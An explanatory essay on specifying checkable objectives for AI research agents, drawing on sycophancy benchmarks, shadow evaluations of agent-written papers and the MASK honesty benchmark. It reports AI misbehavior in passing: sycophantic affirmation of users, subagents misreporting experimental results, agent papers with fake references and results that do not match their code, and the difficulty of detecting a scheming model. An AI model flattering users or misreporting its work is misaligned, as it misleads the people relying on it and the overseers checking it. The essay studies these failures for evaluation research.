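# Turning vague research questions into objectives that AI agents can carry out and be checked on

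## What a checkable research objective consists of

An AI agent is an AI model that works through many steps by itself, running code and using tools. Researchers give agents software to write, theorems to prove and, increasingly, experiments to design and run. Before anyone can check an agent's work, a person has to specify what would count as completing the task. The agent's objective is everything that person tells it to achieve, together with the limits on how it may do so. Scientists have always had to make vague questions precise, but they could do much of this informally and fix a bad definition halfway through a project. An agent may run several hundred experiments using a bad definition before anyone checks.

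"Does this model flatter its users?" is a vague question. Most people understand it at once, but two people answering it separately would probably run different experiments.

### From a question to an objective

Flattery is a construct, meaning something a researcher wants to know about but cannot observe directly. AI researchers mostly study it as sycophancy, a term they use for several behaviors. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists four: agreeing with false factual claims, endorsing what users did in personal conflicts, supporting their political views, and failing to push back on how they frame a request for advice. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, call sycophancy a fragmented construct.

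The choice of definition matters because it can determine whether a reply counts as flattery or candor. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a user who confesses to having probably done something wrong, and a model that replies that the user did what was right for them. The model has contradicted the user, so a test of agreement with users' claims would score the reply as candid. Cheng and colleagues therefore chose a wider construct, social sycophancy, which they define as a model's general affirmation of the user's actions, perspectives and self-image.

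A construct needs an observable consequence, something that would happen in plain view if the model had the trait. Here it could be that when people describe something they did or plan to do, a flattering model tells them it was fine more often than they deserve. The measure then fixes exactly what to count. Cheng and colleagues count an "action endorsement rate":

endorsement rate = affirming replies / (affirming replies + non-affirming replies)

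The formula counts only replies that explicitly endorse the action or decline to endorse it. Of 3,027 general advice questions, the median model gave such a reply to 885, or less than a third. The rate therefore describes only how models behave when they take a side. A researcher who regards polite evasion as a form of flattery would want the denominator to include evasive replies too.

This step, called operationalization, replaces the construct with a stated procedure that yields an observation or a number. The number is a proxy for the construct, and how well it captures the construct is a separate question, called construct validity.

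An endorsement rate of 60% means little without a baseline to compare it with, since people who ask for advice are often in the right. On the advice questions, human respondents endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the average for the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested was 48% higher. They also took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the voters had answered yes. The human baseline for these posts is therefore 0% by construction, and the models sided with the user in 51% of cases. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised questions about these human baselines in a letter to *Science* that the blog Simanaitis Says (2026) quotes. The concern is valid because a forum that votes on strangers' misbehavior is only one standard of candor. A user's friends or a counselor would provide others, and the same model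 would look more or less flattering against them.

The next part is the success criterion, the rule for which results count as an answer. The researcher has to set it before the run. Without one, an agent that found a rate of 45% for the model and 39% for humans could truthfully report either that the model flatters its users or that it behaves about as people do.

Constraints are the conditions an agent must respect. In experiments, the main one is usually to change nothing except the thing under study, which is harder than it sounds. SycEval, a widely used kind of sycophancy test, scripts a user's objection and records whether the model abandons a correct answer. In its published result, models gave in more when the objection came before their answer than when it came after. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that in the milder versions of the script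 only the early objection named a rival answer. They added a late objection that also named one. Naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched the user's assertion by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points, and when naming was held equal, the timing effect reversed in three of the five model conditions.

The budget limits how much time, money or computation the agent may spend, and it can change the answer as well as make it less precise. Gupta and colleagues drew 20 replies to each item in each condition. If a model caves in a fifth of its replies to each item, its most likely reply is still not to cave, so a researcher who looked only at that reply would record a caving rate of zero.

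The last part of a checkable objective is the evaluator, the program, model or person that scores an agent's work. Gupta and colleagues scored multiple-choice items with a program that matches the answer letter, and free-form replies with a second language model. To check that model, they had four people label 48 replies without seeing its verdicts. They measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance. The model's kappa with the annotators' majority label was 0.70, and the annotators' average kappa with one another was 0.63. These results are decent support for using the model as a judge, but they also suggest that the annotators did not fully agree on what caving looks like.

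An evaluator's quality depends largely on its rules for hard cases, and warmth is the hard case when judging sycophancy. *SyPS* (2026) instructs its judge not to count empathy as sycophancy unless the reply also validates the user's framing or conclusion. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which relies on people's ratings of whole conversations, treats excitement as one of three components of sycophancy, along with uncritical agreement and obsequiousness. A gushing reply can therefore raise the score without conceding anything. Agreement can also be correct, so SycoDrift, described in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), labels each user claim for validity, stakes and openness to help the grader distinguish proper agreement from agreement where the user needed correcting.

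With all the parts in place, an objective for an agent might read as follows (the numbers are only for illustration):

> Estimate how often model M explicitly endorses the user's action, on 1,000 advice questions with human answers and 1,000 forum posts in which voters judged the user to be at fault. Sample 20 of M's replies to each question and post. Do not change the questions, the judge model or the judge's instructions. Answer "yes" if M's rate is at least 10 percentage points above the human rate on both sets, "no" if it is less than 5 points above on both, and "undecided" otherwise. Spend at most $500.

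Anyone could dispute the 10 points, or the forum. The original question contained nothing definite enough to dispute.

### Well-structured and ill-structured problems

Herbert Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, described the distance between these two kinds of problem. Simon, one of the founders of AI research, listed six marks of a well-structured problem:

1. There is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
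2. Some "problem space" can represent the starting state, the goal and every state in between.
3. The same space can represent the possible moves, including ones the solver might consider but could not legally make.
4. It can also represent anything the solver learns about the problem on the way.
5. If the solver acts on the outside world, the representation matches the laws of nature with complete accuracy.
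6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation.

An ill-structured problem lacks some of these. Simon argued that almost all problems do. Even proving a theorem in formal logic can be ill-structured, although a mechanical proof checker provides a definite criterion. A good prover may borrow an analogy or a model from outside the formal language, and then the original problem space no longer contains everything the prover knows. In chess, a best move exists in principle, but no program could compute it, so programmers substituted an approximate evaluation function. The move that maximizes this function may still lose the game.

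Designing a house is a less structured problem. The architect starts with a family size and a budget but no test for a good house. On Simon's account, the architect then breaks the house into parts and recalls the requirements for each part or looks them up in handbooks. The heating system, for example, has to hold a certain indoor temperature against a certain outdoor minimum, which is an ordinary engineering problem. The task is "well structured in the small, but ill structured in the large". Simon concluded that problems become well structured only as someone prepares them for a solver, and that much of the effort in problem solving goes into this preparation. Simon did not think preparation was the only real work, because if it were, a person who got a series of similar tasks would find only the first of them a problem.

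Simon also described two problems with working piece by piece. The architect may satisfy a requirement early and violate it later without noticing, and may never think of some requirements that belong in the design. A researcher writing an objective can make the same mistakes, but the agent then works hard on whatever the researcher remembered.

Simon saw a continuum, with no class of problems closed to machines. In the same year, Rittel and Webber (1973) argued in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* that problems of social policy are "wicked" and cannot be described definitively. They added that a pluralistic society has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity. The flattery question is partly wicked. Counting endorsements is straightforward, but how much candor a chatbot owes to a distressed user is partly a question of values, which more careful counting will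 not settle.

Language models can now do some of the preparation. In *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models*, Wray, Kirk and Laird (2024) built agents that turn a plain-language description of a class of problems into a semi-formal specification. An older kind of reasoning system then used the specification to solve problems in that class. They called the result preliminary, and the method still relies on a person to say what the problem is in the initial description.

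### Operationalism

The physicist Percy Bridgman took the most radical view of the step from construct to measure. He wrote in 1927 that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations" that scientists use to measure it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts, Bridgman had produced pressures so high that every existing gauge broke, and he had to ask what "pressure" meant where no instrument could measure it. The standard objection is that one concept can have many measuring procedures. People measure a table with a ruler and the distance to the moon with the travel time of light, and call both lengths. Bridgman answered that these are strictly two concepts, which may share a name for convenience as long as the procedures give the same numbers wherever both apply. The philosopher Carl Hempel replied that this would create endless new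 concepts and defeat the aim of a simple, unified science. Also, if the procedure defines the concept, no measure can ever be a bad one. Few people now hold the strict form of the doctrine, but Bridgman's caution about shared names is useful in studying sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports three sycophancy scores side by side, for caving on facts, mirroring opinions and protecting the user's self-image. All three are proportions, but that alone is no reason to think they measure the same thing.

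### Whether finding problems is a separate skill

Some people may be better at preparing problems than at solving problems others have prepared. The best-known evidence comes from a 1960s study in which the psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi watched 31 male art students each compose and draw a still life from a choice of 27 objects. Before each student began to draw, an observer noted how many objects he handled, how unusual his choices were and how closely he explored them. Five artists and critics then rated the drawings for qualities including originality and craftsmanship, without knowing who had made them. The combined score for behavior before drawing had a correlation of 0.54 with originality and 0.28 with craftsmanship, and the second figure is too low to distinguish from chance in so small a group. The difference between these correlations is the main reason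 to think that preparing and solving problems are separate skills.

The psychologists later traced 27 of the students. Sawyer reports in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* that the problem finders were far more successful five years after graduation, and that eight of the 11 students who had explored least had left art altogether. Sawyer, a former doctoral student of Csikszentmihalyi, calls the findings decisive, which seems too strong. The sample is tiny, the critics agreed only loosely about originality, and a career in art depends on much besides talent. Women at the same school had outscored the men on creativity tests, yet none of them was exhibiting 18 years after graduation. Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi warned against concluding that handling more objects causes originality. The study supports a link between exploring before starting and producing original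 work, at least in drawing.

Simon reported that a computer program, given the right data, could rediscover in minutes laws that had taken scientists years, and inferred that creativity is fast problem solving. Csikszentmihalyi answered that the original discoverers had to work out which data they needed, whereas Simon had done this for the program. A person who writes an objective for an agent also does this part of the work for it.

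### The agent loop

Once it has an objective, an agent works in a loop. It proposes something, such as a hypothesis, a piece of code or a new prompt, and tries it. The evaluator scores the result, and the agent uses the score to revise its proposal. The loop repeats until the agent meets the success criterion or exhausts the budget. If the agent keeps every change that raises the score and drops the rest, the procedure is called hill-climbing.

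Suppose the task is to make a model flatter less. The agent writes a new system prompt, collects the model's replies to the advice questions, has the judge count endorsements, and keeps the prompt if the rate has moved closer to the human one. Simon's 1973 paper describes a similar early design, a simplified chess program with separate parts that generate moves, evaluate them, and update the position after the opponent replies. An important difference is that the chess program has an opponent, so it soon loses pieces if its evaluation function is poor. A research agent may get no feedback from outside its evaluator, in which case whatever the objective leaves out has no influence on what the agent keeps.

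Takagi (2023), in *Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research*, divides research into constructing a question, generating hypotheses and verifying them. The loop covers the last two. Takagi reserves "autonomous" for work done without human intervention, prior design or preparation. By that standard, an agent with a carefully written objective is not very autonomous, even if it runs unattended for a long time.

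### What exactly is vague

A research question can be vague in its topic, its method or its standard of success, and each kind of vagueness has a different remedy.

A vague topic such as "flattery" doesn't specify which construct to measure. The researcher can pick one meaning, or use several measures and give each a distinct name. An agent can help by listing the possible meanings, but if it picks one without telling the researcher, it may answer a different question from the one the researcher intended.

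A vague method is often harmless. Nobody needs to tell an agent how to prove a theorem, because a proof checker accepts any valid proof. The method needs more care when the result is a measurement, because changing the method can change the result. Gupta and colleagues took a published finding about early and late objections, in which only the early objection named an answer. When they made the late one name an answer too, the finding reversed in three of five model conditions. An agent can still choose the method in such cases if the constraints specify what it must hold fixed.

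Vagueness about the standard of success is the most serious kind for an agent, because the loop cannot run without a score. If the researcher does not set a standard, the agent has to make one up, possibly after seeing the results. For example, "Find out whether the model flatters its users too much" has a fairly clear topic once someone defines flattery as endorsement, and an agent could devise many sound ways to collect the replies. However, the agent cannot finish until someone decides what level of endorsement counts as excessive.

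## Why vague research goals resist automation

An agent that lacks a standard of success still finishes and hands in something that looks like an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined how good such answers are. They gave an agent the central question of a research paper that was not yet public, then asked the researchers who wrote it to grade the result as they would a conference submission. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent cannot find the answer online, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

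### The shadow evaluations

The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The "Personas" paper came from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. It examines whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits that researchers can measure and control by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The agent had to produce a method for shifting traits, evidence on whether the traits are independent or combine, and at least one test of their effect on a behavior it had not trained the model for.

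The "TabPFN" paper, by Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto and others, concerns models that make predictions from tables of data. These models get worse without warning when new data differ from the examples they were given. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy becomes "materially worse" but not when the data change harmlessly. The alarm also had to use some feature specific to this kind of model.

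Both questions are far more specific than "Does this model flatter its users?", but they don't specify which datasets to use or how large an effect would be enough to answer them. The overall goal was a paper good enough for a top conference, and the agents knew that graders would use the NeurIPS review form.

Each agent had six days, including a one-day extension. It also had $3,000 for model calls, separate credits for computing chips, a virtual machine and access to the open web. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold (software that lets a model use tools, keep files and start subagents). They could send drafts to a subagent that saw only the finished paper, and to three outside AI reviewing tools. The researchers intervened to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for more readable prose.

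The graders rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (1–4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (1–4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (1–4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (1–4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (1–6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence (1–5) | 4 | 5 |

The agents did much better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the 11 coauthors surveyed beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors. The graders also thought the agents' opening hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

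Kirgis and colleagues identified five kinds of failure in the logs: poor judgment about what a publishable result requires, uncreative responses to flaws in the research design, failure to back out of dead ends, poor awareness of time and money, and drift from instructions. They then repeated the TabPFN task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own scaffold, Codex, and saw nearly all of these again. This agent did find a real dataset with shifted data, whereas the earlier one had relied mostly on artificial shifts. But it spent most of its $3,000 testing hypotheses and ran out of money in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

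### Which failures come from a missing standard

The choice of data is the clearest case. The Personas agent picked five traits by hand (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) and measured each mainly by the share of the model's words that appeared on a list for that trait. The grader David Africa pointed out that this measure is partly circular, since a model fine-tuned on cheerful text will use more cheerful words. An objective that named the traits and the measure would have prevented this, or at least let people criticize the choice before the run.

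The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and dismissed all of them within 14 hours. It then wrote a paper concluding that detectors built on the model's internals have no advantage over simpler ones. Nguyen called this "proof by example", because a few failed attempts don't show that every other attempt would fail. The experiments also had too little data to detect a real effect reliably. A success criterion could have stated how much evidence a negative answer needs. The instructions made matters worse by requiring a paper and giving the agent no way to report that the question was still open.

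The agents' response to criticism fits the same explanation. In fifteen rounds of revision, their own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the flaws that the human graders later raised. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Caveats adequately address the complaint that a paper claims too much, but they don't help answer the research question. No part of the objective measured progress on that question.

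Other failures involved clear instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, and only one agent used the paid review as instructed. Kirgis and colleagues attribute these failures to agents losing track of instructions as they compress their working memory during a long run.

Both OpenClaw runs ended with less than half of the API budget spent, and one agent declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. It is unclear whether a missing standard explains this, because agents also stop early on tasks with a score. PostTrainBench scores agents on how well they train small language models, and according to its leaderboard, testers had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time was up.

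This division of the failures is an inference, because nobody has rerun these questions with a sharper success criterion. The study's coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgment or became locked into an early idea. It is also hard to separate the effects of a missing standard from those of poor judgment. An experienced researcher can often work from a vague question because they know, without written instructions, how much data a claim needs and which results colleagues would find interesting. The agents had to supply that knowledge themselves and did so badly.

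### What a score does for the search

Without a usable score, an agent cannot rank two attempts, so it cannot improve its work by repeatedly keeping the better one. The TabPFN agent went through ten rounds of review and revision, and every round returned "Weak Reject". That verdict may have been accurate, but because it never changed, it could not show whether one draft was better than another. By contrast, a drop in error rate from 30% to 29% shows which of two attempts is better, even if both are poor. The written reviews contained more information, but they listed fatal problems among many small ones, and the agent gave both kinds similar weight. When the reviewing tools gave conflicting assessments, both agents relied too heavily on the most lenient tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer.

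A lack of feedback also makes it hard to tell a dead end from slow progress. A failed experiment can mean that the idea is wrong, that the code has a bug or that the test was too small. If one of six approaches works, and a test has a 40% chance of detecting an approach that works, an agent that tests each one once will miss the good approach 60% of the time. Its results will then look the same as those of a thorough search that found nothing. The TabPFN agent gave up on its approaches too early and then spent too long on a paper reporting that they had failed.

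Finally, an agent with a vague goal has no clear stopping point. *pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026) describes a system of 23 specialized agents that turns a researcher's hypothesis into a draft paper. Early versions often kept revising long after the main results were solid, which wasted money and sometimes made the paper worse. The builders now limit iterations and have the system ask a person for direction when further work seems unlikely to add much. They do not consider the problem fully solved, because a system can keep producing text without adding scientific value.

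### Three conditions behind recent successes

Abdelmoneum and colleagues argue that many recent successes of research agents depend on a bounded domain, a short evaluation loop and an automatic objective. Their main example is AutoResearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent edits a single file to try to improve the training of a small language model. Each training run lasts at most five minutes, and the score is how well the model predicts text it has not seen. An agent could complete about 1,700 runs in six days, one after another, while the agents in the shadow evaluations got fifteen rounds of self-review.

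Most of the successes that Kirgis and colleagues list fit this description. Agents have beaten human experts at speeding up the training of small language models and at using weaker models to train stronger ones. In both tasks, the agents had one number to raise.

These conditions come from the introduction to a report on one system, which draws on a handful of examples, so they are better seen as a useful summary than as a tested theory. The most important condition is having an objective, because a search has no direction without one, while a slow loop or a wide domain only makes the search take more time and resources.

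Academic research weakens all three conditions. The space of possible ideas has no clear boundary, and it may take years to see whether a result is important. Some parts of the work, such as a step in a proof, can still be checked. Abdelmoneum and colleagues therefore require their system to produce named intermediate documents and pass checks at each stage, but they warn that these checks cannot certify that a paper is correct or new.

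In one apparent counterexample, the technology news site The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a "fairly underspecified prompt". Post-training turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. OpenAI said delegating the work saved its researchers several weeks. The case suggests that people don't always need to write out the whole objective. But post-training has many established benchmarks, so the agent could probably have found a score even if the prompt did not supply one. An agent given a new question about personality traits would have far fewer existing measures to use.

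### A larger test with 117 papers

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents even less direction. Each agent received the name of a computer science field, such as computer vision or operating system design, and some brief guidelines. It chose a question, ran experiments and wrote a paper. The three agents were Codex (running OpenAI's GPT-5.4), Kimi Code (Moonshot AI's K2.5) and Claude Code (Anthropic's Opus 4.6). Each made three attempts in each of 13 fields, producing 117 papers in total.

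The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which receives only the manuscript, scored the papers from 0 to 10. The three agents also reviewed every paper with access to its code and results, and the researchers inspected the files themselves.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from the manuscript alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Drop when reviewers also saw code and results | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.86 |
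| Papers with underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Papers whose experiments departed from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |
| Papers that did not match their code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with fake or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |

On manuscripts alone, Claude Code appeared to match human researchers, but this mostly reflects how little the automatic reviewer's scores varied between stronger and weaker papers. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45, between the averages for papers that ICLR, another leading AI conference, had rejected (5.34) and accepted (5.59). Human reviewers had scored the same accepted papers 1.52 points above the rejected ones, while the automatic reviewer separated them by only 0.25. The researchers judged that its reviews favored accepting 52% of the papers ICLR had rejected. The agents in the shadow evaluations took praise from this same tool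 too seriously.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference, and that weak experiments were the main reason. More computing power did not help. When they reran eight of the fields with Codex on faster chips, the average score from reviewers who saw the files fell from 4.51 to 4.26.

About half of the papers had underpowered experiments, which was also the TabPFN paper's fatal flaw. The guidelines had told the agents to write down what would confirm or refute their hypothesis, so asking an agent for a success criterion does not ensure a good experiment. The mismatched results and references are a different problem, because someone can check a number against a results file without a theory of what makes research good. Unlike the other study, Kirgis and colleagues found no fabricated results in their final papers. They used a newer model and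 a far larger budget, and they had told the main agent to double-check its subagents, which misreported results five times.

The larger study also has weaknesses. Each paper cost about $9 and took the agents four to 13 hours on average, so the experiments were bound to be small. The human inspectors checked mainly for integrity and left novelty to the automatic reviewers, whose judgment the study gives reason to doubt.

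### When human judgment is unreliable too

If no program can score the work, the obvious alternative is to have an expert judge it. That worked in the shadow evaluations, where experts could easily see the papers' flaws. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers research that experts judge poorly. The paper distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria and answers that experts agree on, from fuzzy tasks, which do not. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people reliably recognize a bus in a photograph even though they would struggle to write down the rule. The tasks that are hard to supervise are fuzzy ones on which human judgment is systematically wrong.

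A central example is judging whether a new AI model is "scheming", or covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Researchers can't safely test this by putting a powerful model where it could do serious harm. They must instead use proxies such as honesty tests, decide how much each result reveals about the model, and combine the results into an overall probability. Errors can enter at each step, particularly when combining the evidence. Suppose that each of ten studies doubles the odds that a model is safe. If the studies are independent, they multiply the odds by 2^10, or 1,024. If all ten are the same piece of evidence in different forms, the odds only double. Treating them as independent in that case would overstate the odds by a factor of about 500, even if every study were sound.

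Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect errors by agents to be harder to find. Training on human approval tends to remove only the errors that people notice. Agents that share weights and training data are likely to share blind spots. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for, such as choosing a file name that reveals to the model under study that it is being tested.

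Science has often recovered from bad collective judgment. Physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues reply that this kind of correction requires safe feedback, whereas a false verdict that a model is safe could lead a company to release it before anyone finds the error. Their argument is strongest for decisions like this that can't be retried, and much weaker for a study of flattery, which a later team can correct. It is also theoretical, since they do not measure how often such errors get past reviewers.

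The proposed remedies are incomplete. Developers could train agents on similar tasks that are easier to check and rely on the skill carrying over, but they would need a way to grade the hard task to confirm that it had. They could also break a hard judgment into easier ones, an approach known as scalable oversight, but some of the pieces will still need judgment, and existing methods do not properly combine uncertain answers that depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing such methods on completed research whose answers are known but too recent for a model to have seen in training.

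### Small samples and newer models

The shadow evaluations are weak evidence on their own. They cover two questions, both in AI, and five runs including pilots. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had answered the same questions in their own way, and were coauthors of the study. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the study's leaders say they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI, which could have influenced their choices. These biases matter less for a strong reject than for a borderline score, and whether a paper meets a page limit does not depend on the grader's taste. The agents' own reviewer also rejected every draft, but it never saw a good paper, so it may reject everything.

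Models have also improved quickly. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5, a stronger model whose abilities in frontier AI research Anthropic had deliberately limited. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier quickly. Fable introduced new ideas, while Opus 4.8, the model in the shadow evaluations, made mostly marginal changes. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people tried to make a training script run faster. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

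Both of those tasks have a score, so results on them are weak evidence of progress on open-ended work. The more recent evidence on such work is mostly negative. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard for an employee, including the two that lead the group's index of AI capabilities. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reports that early evidence from a test called InnovationEval suggests AI cannot yet automate AI research and development.

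*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The evidence for a gap is fairly good, but the evidence that it is growing is weaker. Showing growth would require repeated measurements of open-ended work, and Kapoor and Narayanan have so far run one round of their shadow evaluations, which they plan to repeat regularly with better models.

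The size of the gap matters for forecasts of AI progress because of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that AI as Normal Technology applies to research. If agents make a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leave the rest unchanged, then:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If half the work in a project becomes 100 times faster, the whole project becomes only about twice as fast. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much is hill-climbing on well-specified objectives.

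## Choosing a measure that stands for the concept

An agent told to raise a number will often succeed, whether or not the number measures what the researcher wanted to know. Someone has to judge whether it does, preferably before the run. Psychologists have worked on this problem for decades because they cannot directly observe most of what they study, such as anxiety or intelligence.

### Construct validity

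An air force can check an aptitude test for pilots by waiting to see who passes flight training, but no single outcome shows whether a questionnaire measures anxiety. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that for tests like this, researchers should set out a theory of how the concept relates to other things, at least some of them observable, and then see whether test scores behave as the theory predicts. If the theory says people become more anxious before surgery, their scores should rise then. If the scores stay flat, either the test or the theory could be at fault, and it may take several more studies to find out which.

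Unlike Bridgman, Cronbach and Meehl treated the construct as distinct from any one procedure for measuring it, so a measure can be wrong. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added in 1959 that researchers should compare measures of different traits as well as different measures of one trait. Two questionnaires on unrelated traits may give similar scores only because some people agree with every statement they read.

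A researcher can turn these ideas into four questions about a proposed measure:

- Coverage: does it take in the whole concept, or only the part that is easy to measure?
- Agreement: does it agree with other measures of the same concept?
- Separation: does it stay apart from measures of other things?
- Prediction: does it predict what the concept should predict?

How well a measure stands for a concept is a matter of degree. For instance, the automatic reviewer that Zhang and colleagues used agreed with human reviewers, but only weakly.

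### Telling lies apart from mistakes

Suppose a researcher wants an agent to make a language model more honest. Honesty is a matter of whether statements match beliefs, so someone who says something false may be honest but wrong. An obvious proxy for honesty is the share of factual questions that the model answers correctly. This share is easy to compute, and false answers can seem dishonest, but it measures accuracy, which is a matter of whether beliefs match the facts.

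Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, argue that many supposed tests of honesty measure accuracy. Their own test has more than 1,500 examples written or selected by people. The tester first asks the model about a fact, without giving it a reason to lie, to find out what it believes. The tester then puts the model in a situation that pushes it toward a false answer and checks whether its answer contradicts that belief.

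Suppose a model works for a company's press office. A reporter asks whether the company's new battery passed its safety test, and the true answer is no.

| Belief, when asked neutrally | Statement to the reporter | Is the statement true? | Is it honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It failed | "It failed" | Yes | Yes |
| It failed | "It passed" | No | No |
| It passed | "It passed" | No | Yes |
| It passed | "It failed" | Yes | No |

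The lie in the second row and the honest mistake in the third get the same accuracy score. Accuracy can also rank a less honest model above a more honest one. Suppose model A knows the answers to 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions but lies 30% of the time under pressure, while model B knows only 60% of the answers and never lies. Under pressure, A makes true statements 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, where the second term covers lies that happen to be true), and B makes them 60% of the time. An agent optimizing this score would choose A, and it could raise the score further by teaching the model more facts.

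MASK's best-supported feature is that it separates honesty from accuracy. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate on their benchmark but no more honest. Most leading models did well on existing truthfulness tests but lied fairly often under pressure. This disagreement alone does not show which kind of test measures honesty better. The result on model size helps decide between them, because larger models generally know more, so a test whose scores rise with size may well be measuring knowledge.

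It is less clear whether the benchmark separates honesty from other traits. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), a study that uses the benchmark, lists its six kinds of situation. They include hiding facts that the model learned from its instructions, doubling down on an earlier falsehood, making up statistics, and continuing a draft that already contains falsehoods. Another is producing misinformation on request. A model that does this contradicts what it believes, but it does not deceive the person who requested the text. A low score in this situation may reflect a willingness to follow harmful orders more than a tendency to lie to users.

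The measure deliberately covers only part of the concept. People can deceive each other with carefully chosen true statements or by leaving something out, and comparing a statement with a belief detects neither. A test of lying under pressure also doesn't show how often a model lies when it isn't under pressure.

The procedure also depends on treating the neutral answer as the model's belief. This is reasonable if the model has no motive to lie in the neutral setting, but a model that told the same lie in both settings would count as honest. Researchers could look for such cases by comparing MASK with a different kind of measure, such as one based on the model's internal activity. Any model on which the two disagreed would deserve a closer look.

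Prediction matters most to anyone who plans to use the score as an objective. A model that does well on MASK should also lie less in situations unlike those in the test, such as when it reports the results of its own experiments. Subagents in the shadow evaluations sometimes misreported theirs. A researcher could test whether models with higher MASK scores misreport results less often, excluding honest mistakes. Ren and colleagues found that simple interventions on a model's internal representations raised its honesty score, but a higher score is only useful if the model also becomes more honest in tasks like reporting experiments.

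### Reviews of existing benchmarks

Few benchmark designers go through all these checks. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) screened papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences and selected 445 that introduced language-model benchmarks. Then 29 experts read them and recorded what each benchmark was said to measure, which tasks it used and how it scored them.

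Only 16% of the benchmarks came with statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty for comparing models. About 27% used convenience samples, meaning tasks that were easy to get hold of, which may not cover the whole concept. For example, math exams taken without a calculator use numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score does not show that a model can handle awkward ones. Other benchmarks do not separate the skill they are meant to measure from other skills. If a logic puzzle requires an elaborate answer format, a model that solves the puzzle but gets the format wrong will appear bad at logic.

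The review makes eight recommendations:

1. Define the phenomenon.
2. Measure that phenomenon and nothing else.
3. Choose a representative set of tasks.
4. Acknowledge the limits of reused datasets.
5. Prepare for contamination, which happens when test questions end up in a model's training data.
6. Compare models with proper statistics.
7. Analyze the errors that models make.
8. Justify the claim that the benchmark measures what it should.

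The last recommendation is the most demanding because it requires an argument as well as good procedure. The review mostly examines what researchers reported, so some benchmarks may be better than their papers suggest. But someone choosing a benchmark for an agent to optimize usually has only the paper to judge it by.

Epoch AI has begun to grade benchmarks. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that one had been graded "Verified" and three "Flawed", while there was too little information to grade four others. Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate how common flaws are, particularly since Epoch chose which ones to review.

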